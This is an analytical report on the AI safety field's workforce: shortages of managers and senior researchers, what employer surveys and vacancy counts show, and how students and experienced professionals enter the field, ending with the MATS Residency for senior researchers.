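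Fast growth can create a shortage of supervisors even if every junior finds a job. Suppose an eighth of an organization's staff are managers and nobody has left. If it has grown by 25% a year, about half of the staff have been there for at least three years, and a quarter of those would have to be managers. If it has doubled every year, only an eighth have been there that long, and all of them would have to be managers. An organization growing that fast, as FAR.AI reportedly was, must either promote people within three years or hire managers from outside.

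### What employers told BlueDot and 80,000 Hours

MATS has an interest in people believing that research leads are scarce. It asks donors to fund the training of researchers, and Kidd told Into AI Safety that it selects those it can most quickly turn into leads. But its fellows are mostly in their twenties, so it gains nothing from reporting that employers have little room for juniors, which makes that part of the finding more credible. MATS's choice of interviewees is a more likely source of bias, because they probably came largely from organizations that already knew its fellows.

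BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty is finding people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about the risks. Employers accepted either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as proof. They knew that few candidates had five years in AI safety, so they also considered people who had done excellent similar work elsewhere. BlueDot recommends its own free course to capable people who lack knowledge of the field, so it has a reason to stress missing knowledge but little reason to exaggerate employers' wish for independence.

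80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on responses from 38 people who run leading organizations, gives a different list of shortages. Employers struggled most to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI, and senior researchers weren't on the list. For jobs outside technical research, several respondents thought that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a course or fellowship to be ready.

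The 2026 career review is closer to MATS's findings. In surveys by 80,000 Hours and a grantmaker, organizations had the most trouble filling senior posts in management and operations, such as chief operating officer and director of operations. One expert found good programme managers much harder to hire than researchers, because fewer people wanted the job.

Evidence from outside MATS therefore points more clearly to a shortage of managers than to a shortage of senior scientists. However, the sources aren't fully independent, because 80,000 Hours has consulted Kidd, and in a field of this size the same heads of organizations have probably answered several of these surveys.

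It also isn't clear how much a manager needs to know about AI safety. In 2024 MATS found that organizations often succeeded in hiring amplifiers with little previous exposure to the field. Two years later, 80,000 Hours warned experienced managers that employers might reject them early for lacking that exposure. One reason it gives is that staff are too busy with urgent work to train newcomers. Some employers have started reading groups and internal mentoring for new staff. If knowledge of the field is the obstacle, these could prepare an outside manager much faster than a 25-year-old could gain ten years of management experience.

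### What 69 vacancies can show

On 17 June 2026, a project called AIS Hiring Snapshot collected all 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organizations from their own recruitment systems. According to the project's report, *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), 6% of the jobs (about four) were open to early-career applicants and 46% (about 32) had an explicitly senior title.

The remaining 33 or so jobs went into neither group. The project counted a job as open to early-career people only if its title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience, so a plain "research engineer" job with no stated minimum was left unclassified. The early-career share could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if none of these jobs was open to a good beginner, to about 54%, if all of them were.

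The senior group is also broad. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) lists "manager", "lead" and "founding" among the words that make a title senior, so an events manager with no staff and a founding engineer a year out of university would both qualify. Only 11 of the advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four. Someone who graduated at 22 could have four years of experience at 26, younger than the median MATS fellow.

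AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that more than half of the jobs were at two organizations, the interpretability company Goodfire and the Center for AI Safety. Goodfire had 24, the Center for AI Safety had 15, and METR had three. Redwood Research and GovAI were missing because their job pages couldn't be read automatically. Anthropic had a similar share of early-career openings, but the project left it out of the total because most of its jobs aren't in safety.

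Larger counts give very different shares of senior jobs. Weronika (2026), a fellow working on recruitment into the field, analysed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs posted on the 80,000 Hours job board over three years and classed 349, or just under 10%, as leadership roles. Leadership titles included "chief", "head" and "director" but not "senior", "lead" or "manager", which probably explains much of the gap with 46%. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) sorted jobs by experience instead. Most were for people with one to four or five to nine years of experience, and few were for complete beginners or very senior people. A team lead with six years' experience would be senior in the June count, mid-career on the job board and outside Weronika's leadership group.

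The job board's tags also show that employers seldom advertise for research and management together. Of the 1,571 postings that asked for research, 148 (about 9%) also asked for management. In the leadership postings, management was a main skill in 52% and research in under 9%. If employers badly need researchers who can supervise, they may look for them privately, or hire researchers and expect them to take on supervision later. Weronika cautions that the tags cover only the main skills for each job.

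### Why vacancies don't describe the staff

An advertisement stays up until the employer finds someone or gives up, so jobs that are hard to fill are overrepresented among those advertised on any given day. For example, suppose an organization hires ten juniors and two seniors a year, and takes one month to fill each junior job and six months to fill each senior one. On an average day, it would have 0.8 junior vacancies and one senior vacancy. More than half of its vacancies would be senior, although seniors make up only a sixth of its hires.

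We would therefore expect a large senior share in the June count if the staff were mostly junior and senior people were hard to find. But an organization that already had many senior staff and was hiring more could produce the same share. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how long each job had been open and who already worked there.

Public postings probably understate the demand for senior staff, according to both 80,000 Hours and AIS Hiring Snapshot, because some recruitment is private. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience but may not advertise for them. Postings can also understate junior hiring, since an organization that recruits its juniors from fellowships such as MATS may never need to post an entry-level job. A single advertisement can also lead to several hires.

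### What employers mean by "senior"

None of these sources reports employers asking for people of a particular age. Teichman's interviewees wanted researchers who could set an agenda, work without much guidance and supervise others. BlueDot's interviewees wanted independence, which a candidate could show with a few projects. The senior posts in the 80,000 Hours review require experience of managing people and running an organization. Those posts depend more directly on years of work, since it is hard to learn to manage without doing it.

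These meanings can describe different people. A 28-year-old who has designed and finished two good safety projects alone may be what BlueDot's employers want, but never have managed anyone. A 50-year-old operations director from a charity has the management experience but might need months to understand the research. Hiring either would relieve a shortage of "senior" staff, but only the director would help much at an organization with 20 researchers and no managers.

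Teichman's report uses the word "senior" loosely. It says organizations typically hire senior researchers who can set research agendas, but also that they strongly prefer iterators, who work on agendas set by others. The most likely explanation is that employers want experienced iterators, as the AI companies did in 2024. These researchers can design the next experiment without being told, but don't need a new theory of alignment.

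Independence is also hard for employers to judge. Some of Teichman's interviewees thought a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. They relied heavily on references from colleagues they trusted. This puts outsiders at a disadvantage, as it does in fellowship applications, even when the employer mainly cares about independence.

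### AI tools and the value of experience

Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years, and that they now had AI agents build entire software features. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents because they noticed badly designed code and had it corrected. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with good research judgement who could direct AI systems.

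This evidence is testimony from employers and includes no measurement of what junior and senior staff produced. It may also soon be out of date, because 80,000 Hours now describes the leading AI agents as capable of expert-level software engineering. If agents need less correction, the ability to spot poor code will matter less, while deciding what to build or which experiment to run could matter more.

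Kidd agreed that demand for experience was huge, but said on The Cognitive Revolution that the tools are so new that nobody has used them for long, and that young people who have worked with them constantly may be especially good at using them. Both views can be right. Even if a 24-year-old is quicker at running ten agents at once, a senior researcher may notice sooner that all ten are testing the wrong thing. No published study appears to compare junior and senior safety researchers using the same tools on the same problem.

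Evidence from the wider labour market fits the idea that AI favours experienced workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, has fallen since late 2022, according to a July 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, as reported by the news site Forkast. Employment of older workers in the same occupations has held steady or grown. AI's effect on total employment remains small. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the fall among young workers, since technology companies were also cutting back after the pandemic hiring boom. AI safety is a small field that has been growing quickly, so it may not follow the same pattern.

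For AI safety itself, the June count covers a single day, so it can't show a trend. On the 80,000 Hours job board, postings for people with one to four years of experience were among those that grew most in 2023 and 2024, but that was before today's AI agents were available.

AI tools could also affect how people become senior. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* warns that experienced workers may stop delegating to juniors if AI does the work better. In AI safety, this would add to the supervision problem, because senior researchers would be checking agents' experiments in time they could have spent with junior colleagues. The tools might also help by catching errors in a junior's code before a supervisor reads it.

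Most of the technical organizations in Teichman's interviews expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, while Kidd expected amplifiers to be the most sought-after type within a year or two. Both Kidd and these organizations expected AI to take over more of the work of iterators, the type MATS decided in 2024 to favour when choosing fellows.

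## Early recruitment and the entry of experienced people

Fast growth keeps the AI safety workforce young only because most people who enter the field are young. They are young partly because the field has built a clearer entry path for students than for people with established careers.

### From a student group to a first job

As a student at Harvard, Adam Kaufman joined the AI safety group's reading group and met Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, at a retreat. Kaufman then did MATS at Redwood, took time off from college and has worked at Redwood ever since. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, summarizes eight careers of this kind, all of people who came across AI risk or effective altruism before or during their studies. Bergal picked people who seemed to be doing valuable work, so they aren't a random sample.

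Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruitment and training. In 2023 the team surveyed a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked for the four main influences on their careers. A fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 60% named at least one programme or organization that the team was funding, so the team was partly evaluating its own grants. Only a quarter named a university group, even though the sample included promising people at the start of their careers, who are especially likely to mention one.

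Introductory courses reach many more people. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot Impact, with a staff of seven, has reached over 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. That is almost as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025, so either BlueDot uses a wider definition of AI safety work or the headcount missed many of them. Some may also have had their jobs before they took the course.

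These courses are open to people of any age, but the next steps mostly suit young researchers. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for Experienced Professionals* (2026), an invitation to a weekend event in Berkeley, lists a researcher's steps as a BlueDot course, ARENA, SPAR (a part-time remote programme), MATS and then a junior research job. For an operations specialist, it lists the BlueDot course and then "get hired, somehow". Kairos and Constellation, which both run programmes for newcomers, estimated that only about 300 people would train in non-research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 2,000 in research fellowships.

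### Why students are cheaper to reach

Students are easy to find because thousands live around each campus, and many have free evenings and no career to give up. Volunteers can run a reading group. Until spring 2026, Kairos had only three employees to support university groups and run its other programmes. Established professionals are spread across thousands of employers, and nobody has built an equivalent of the student group for them.

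Professionals also cost more to support. MATS paid each fellow $14,400 for three months at its 2023–24 rate. Its new programme for experienced researchers lasts at least six months and pays at least $155,000 a year, so each place costs at least $77,500. BlueDot Impact's Career Transition Grants offer between $20,000 and $200,000 to people moving full time into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000.

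A low cost per person doesn't necessarily mean a low cost per useful year of research. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to estimate the cost of a research year, which it defined as a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as making models robust to adversarial inputs. It illustrated the method with an imaginary $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do will work on safety for 58 years, starting in two years. The programme therefore produces an expected 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars.

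The full model also adjusted for ability, choice of topic, people leaving the profession and the lower value of work done later.

| Use of the money | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate research | 340 |
| One year of an excellent research scientist's work | 170 |
| A student group at a top university | 140 |
| Five years of an excellent doctoral student's work | 35 |

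The centre described most of the inputs as first-pass guesses, so the ranking could easily be wrong. In a companion model, programmes for professionals also compared well with paying a scientist or doctoral student directly. The estimates therefore show that a good student programme could be worth its cost, but not that students are a better investment than professionals.

Young recruits usually have the advantage of more working years ahead, but this matters much less if research is urgent. In the model, research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. At that rate, a 58-year career that starts in two years is worth about 2.9 years of research done now, while a 20-year career that starts today is worth about 4.4. If both start today, the careers are worth nearly the same, and the experienced person will probably get more done in the first few years.

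One reader of Bergal's post expected about half of the people who took up AI safety in the next year to remain permanently behind AI systems in research ability. Someone replied that newcomers can contribute without five years of research experience, especially with AI models to fill the gaps. Another reader asked whether how soon advanced AI arrives should affect the choice between recruiting and direct work. Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. If that is typical, university students are still worth recruiting even if advanced AI arrives soon, though the case for recruiting school pupils is weaker.

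### Are junior researchers more receptive?

Recruiters may also do better with young people because young people are easier to persuade. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers between June and August 2022. A later analysis of the public data found that those with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. They gave higher ratings than more experienced researchers did to the risks from AI that could outperform people at every task.

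This finding has several limits. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI risk much more familiar. It measured opinions, not willingness to change jobs, and years of experience, not age. The analysis also compared one characteristic at a time. Researchers who had thought more about the effects of advanced AI were also more concerned, so part of the difference between juniors and seniors could come from what each group had read.

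Hobbhahn noticed the same pattern in conversations with more than 100 academics, but those were informal. Many researchers at the time didn't know about the subject. Only 39% of the machine learning researchers interviewed in early 2022 had heard of AI alignment, and senior researchers who hadn't heard of it can't be counted as having rejected it.

Experienced people now seem much easier to interest. Lateral Workshop, the Berkeley event, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. The applicants already knew something about AI safety, so this number doesn't measure how receptive the average professional is, but an employer who wants one experienced recruit doesn't need to persuade people who are new to the subject.

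Early recruitment may be one reason entrants are young, though the size of its effect is unclear. Many safety workers come from effective altruism, where the median age of first involvement is 24. But machine learning researchers, most of whom never joined a safety group at university, were about as young as alignment researchers. Without student groups, the AI safety workforce might have been smaller but about as young.

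### Experienced people who tried to enter

The most detailed evidence on experienced entrants comes from two interview studies in 2026. The two professionals who conducted them were trying to move into the field at their own expense, and they acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a problem.

Of about 20 organizations contacted for the first study, 12 responded. The study reports eight interviews, but one was a written answer and another was a second conversation with someone already counted, so there seem to have been seven participants. All were senior staff, in roles such as operations, finance and hiring, and most worked at organizations focused on governance or on recruiting and training people. Nearly all indicated that they usually filled operations and management jobs through personal connections. One said that their colleagues in AI safety were, on average, much younger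 than those in any other sector they had worked in.

The second study added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals and seven with heads of organizations or people who worked in recruitment and training. Most of the professionals came through publicity from the first study. People who had struggled to find work had more reason to volunteer than those who had found it quickly, so the interviews can't show what share of experienced people succeed. The interviewers also didn't separate professionals who had found work from those still looking.

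The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Thirteen people described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had ever attempted. Several problems came up repeatedly:

- **Long hiring processes.** One person went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total.
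- **Unfamiliar experience.** Someone with about 15 years in digital products found that organizations couldn't think of a way to use those skills. A person with ten years in the same line of work heard that they should build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what.
- **Money.** At least three people had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three had obtained a career grant or a paid fellowship.
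- **Little feedback.** Many applicants couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described it badly or had applied at the wrong time.

Seven of the professionals eventually felt they couldn't keep trying. Five had started projects of their own, such as consultancies, and three more were considering it.

A reader with more than 20 years in public health described a similar experience. Several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. The reader answered that public health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information and money. Much the same is true of work at many safety organizations.

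### What employers said

Employers in the second study instead described difficulty choosing from a very large number of applicants. One organization received 670 applications for a single post. Another hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people in each round who looked ready for the next stage. An employer with 20 good candidates for one job has to reject 19 of them, however fair the process is, so a rejection is weak evidence that the employer undervalued someone's experience.

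People with impressive careers didn't always do good work. One organization found that people with strong operations backgrounds were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. A recruiter had met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. Some employers preferred to leave a job unfilled rather than risk hiring the wrong person.

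In the first study, by contrast, several employers who advertised openly received few applications, or heard mostly from people who didn't know the field. The two accounts may differ because they come from different organizations and kinds of job. The head of one small research organization, who had filled the latest vacancy through a recommendation, didn't consider operations hiring a major problem.

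But employers also partly supported the applicants' complaints. Three organizations admitted that they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Five people interviewed about hiring described questions about values that rewarded candidates for attending the right events, joining the right programmes and knowing the right words. A 24-year-old from a university group will often do better on such questions than a 50-year-old hospital manager, even if they care equally about the problem.

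### Commitment or experience

Employers often describe hiring as a choice between juniors who are committed to the mission and seniors who are less committed. In spring 2026, a reviewer of the published evidence on hiring found this trade-off in senior operations jobs, though only from anecdotes. The trade-off matters most in jobs with a lot of freedom. A head of operations makes many decisions that nobody checks, and a poor leader can seriously damage a small organization. The AI governance grantmaker who defended hiring young staff made a similar argument.

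Several participants in the first interview study disagreed. They thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most operations and management jobs in weeks, while good judgement and outside contacts take years or decades to acquire. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety background to work with outside institutions. That person learned what they needed within weeks and greatly improved the organization's efficiency. This is one employer's account of a single success, and organizations may be less willing to describe outside hires who failed.

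Part of the disagreement comes from treating knowledge of the field as a sign of commitment. An experienced newcomer may care a great deal about AI risk without knowing which organizations work on it, while a student who has spent two years in a safety group may know the field's terminology well but mainly want a well-paid job at an AI company. Leaving a secure career while supporting a family is stronger evidence of commitment than knowing the terminology, and few 23-year-olds are in a position to make that sacrifice.

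The applications to Lateral Workshop give some support to both sides. Jacob Brinton, one of the organizers, wrote in *Lateral Workshop Applications* (2026) that most of the unsuccessful applicants he discussed had not absorbed the field's priorities, so employers are right that many experienced people lack this knowledge. But he didn't think it would take very long to learn, and the organizers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain the priorities clearly. They also looked for signs of commitment, such as taking time off work to study.

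Others doubt that people can learn so quickly. The reviewer of the hiring evidence thought outsiders could fill jobs in finance and law, but programme managers usually needed to know the field. In the reviewer's view, people who design fellowships or advise donors needed to know it even better, because they have to judge which work is valuable. The reviewer had been in AI safety for only four months, after organizing effective altruism groups, and was describing a transition still under way.

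A critic of faster routes for professionals also saw some value in the present obstacles because they select determined people, but conceded that family commitments could stop even them. Applicants need savings and free time as well as determination to get through an eight-month hiring process, so it is a poor way to find committed people in their forties.

Nobody appears to have compared how outsiders and insiders perform in the same jobs, so the claim that experienced people can learn the context in weeks is about as well supported as the claim that they can't. The time they need probably depends on the job. An accountant can be useful almost immediately, while someone choosing which research to fund may need a year.

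### Do the same arguments apply to researchers?

Most of this evidence concerns operations, management and policy, so it doesn't necessarily apply to research. The first study deliberately focused on people who build and run organizations, and it did not yet include enough conversations with technical employers. Participants disagreed even about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without a research background, while another thought seniority mattered more.

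A scientist from another field has to learn which problems matter, which approaches have already failed and what would count as progress. Kidd's remarks on The Cognitive Revolution suggest that this can take years. Kidd thinks new research ideas will come mainly from experienced researchers, typically experts in another area. But Kidd also pointed out that most of the prominent people who came up with the field's ideas had spent a long time in scientific doctorates and on LessWrong. The exceptions, such as Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, had no doctorate but had spent years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

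Kidd's view supports recruiting experts, but not expecting them to set a safety research agenda after a few weeks of reading. They may be able to contribute to someone else's agenda much sooner than they can set their own. An experienced machine learning engineer already knows how to train models, run experiments and find mistakes in code, and can rely on a colleague to choose the research question. A mathematician or chemist might need longer, depending on the project.

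Senior researchers have probably also found it easier to enter the field than the interviewed professionals did. Safety teams know how to evaluate their publications, and professors can start safety projects in their own laboratories. AISI and Google DeepMind have recruited professors to senior posts. The complaint that employers overlook willing, experienced applicants is therefore much better supported for generalists than for established machine learning researchers.

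### Advice, workshops and headhunting

Several organizations help professionals who want to change careers. Successif, High Impact Professionals, SteadRise and Probably Good offer free advice online, and High Impact Professionals also runs a six-week course. Consultants for Impact helps people from consulting. In London, LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* brings together mid-career professionals to work on real problems with people already in the field.

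There is little public evidence on how well transition programmes work. The two interviewers behind the interview studies had taken the High Impact Professionals course and were still trying to enter the field when they published the first study. Former participants in transition programmes told them that a meaningful number of people in their cohorts had given up, including some with deep experience in technology and finance. The programmes may still be useful, since advisers can also help people by telling them early that a move is unlikely to work. It is impossible to tell without figures on how many clients find jobs and how many would have found them anyway.

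Lateral Workshop was designed for people who had finished an introductory course and didn't know what to do next. The organizers scheduled it for 11–13 September 2026, with travel and accommodation paid, and planned to keep in touch with participants afterwards. They expanded the event because the applications were better than they had expected. They don't appear to have published how many participants have since found work in the field.

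The organizers of Praxis, held in August 2026, used competition results to find people to invite instead of asking them to apply. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), they expected 40 leading competitive debaters, including 20 national champions from 2009 to 2026. The guests did some reading beforehand and spent two days at talks and discussions. The organizers then helped those who were interested apply for jobs and programmes. Nobody seems to have reported how many got a job or a programme place.

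Even if Praxis recruited people successfully, it may not have made the field much older. Someone who won a championship in 2009 at age 20 would now be about 37, and many recent champions must still be students or new graduates. But Praxis's method could reach older people if recruiters searched for experienced managers or scientists instead of debaters.

A 2026 proposal would build a route for mid-career professionals around this method. Recruiters would invite people with strong records to a short workshop, offer grants to those who wanted to change careers, and match them with advisers or co-founders. According to the proposal, a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach the necessary background reasonably well. A sceptical reader thought that this might be enough for an operations job, but that most people need much more guidance to learn a different way of seeing the world. The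 reader also worried that talented debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy.

Other projects could give the field more management experience without making it older. Joe Hajj, a resident in the Berkeley programme that produced Praxis and Lateral, interviewed more than ten AI safety managers and began testing management workshops. Another resident was building a shared directory that employers could search for promising applicants and participants. The directory should help people who have already been through a fellowship or a hiring round, but could make other outsiders even harder to notice.

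### The MATS Residency

In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS was considering a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. MATS opened applications for the MATS Residency on 25 August 2026 and closed the first round on 31 October. Residents will spend six to 24 months on their own research. They will receive $155,000 to $285,000 a year, benefits and up to $25,000 towards relocation, including costs for a partner and children. These terms remove some of the main reasons a 45-year-old might turn down a fellowship.

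The residency described in MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* has three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people from neighbouring fields, such as machine learning professors and policy researchers, who need time to build a record in AI safety. Anchor offers a two-year research post to people who want to develop an independent agenda. Incubation is for founders of new research programmes or organizations. The residency also considers part-time places for academics on sabbatical, case by case.

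Some residents may be young or lack seniority in some respects. The Bridge track also accepts people who have just finished a doctorate, and MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a leading AI company. MATS judges applicants by the quality of their work rather than their titles, so a 29-year-old with an excellent record could get a place ahead of a professor.

The programme has at most 30 places a year, far fewer than the 2,000 or so research fellowships expected in 2026. Thirty experienced researchers would still be a noticeable addition to a field in which perhaps 150 technical staff have five years' experience. They might do less to relieve the shortage of supervisors, because MATS is paying them to do independent research and doesn't list supervising juniors among their duties.

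The programme has no results yet. By early December 2026, MATS was due to be interviewing shortlisted applicants or giving them paid work tests. It planned to make its first final offers in late December, and the first residents will start in early 2027.
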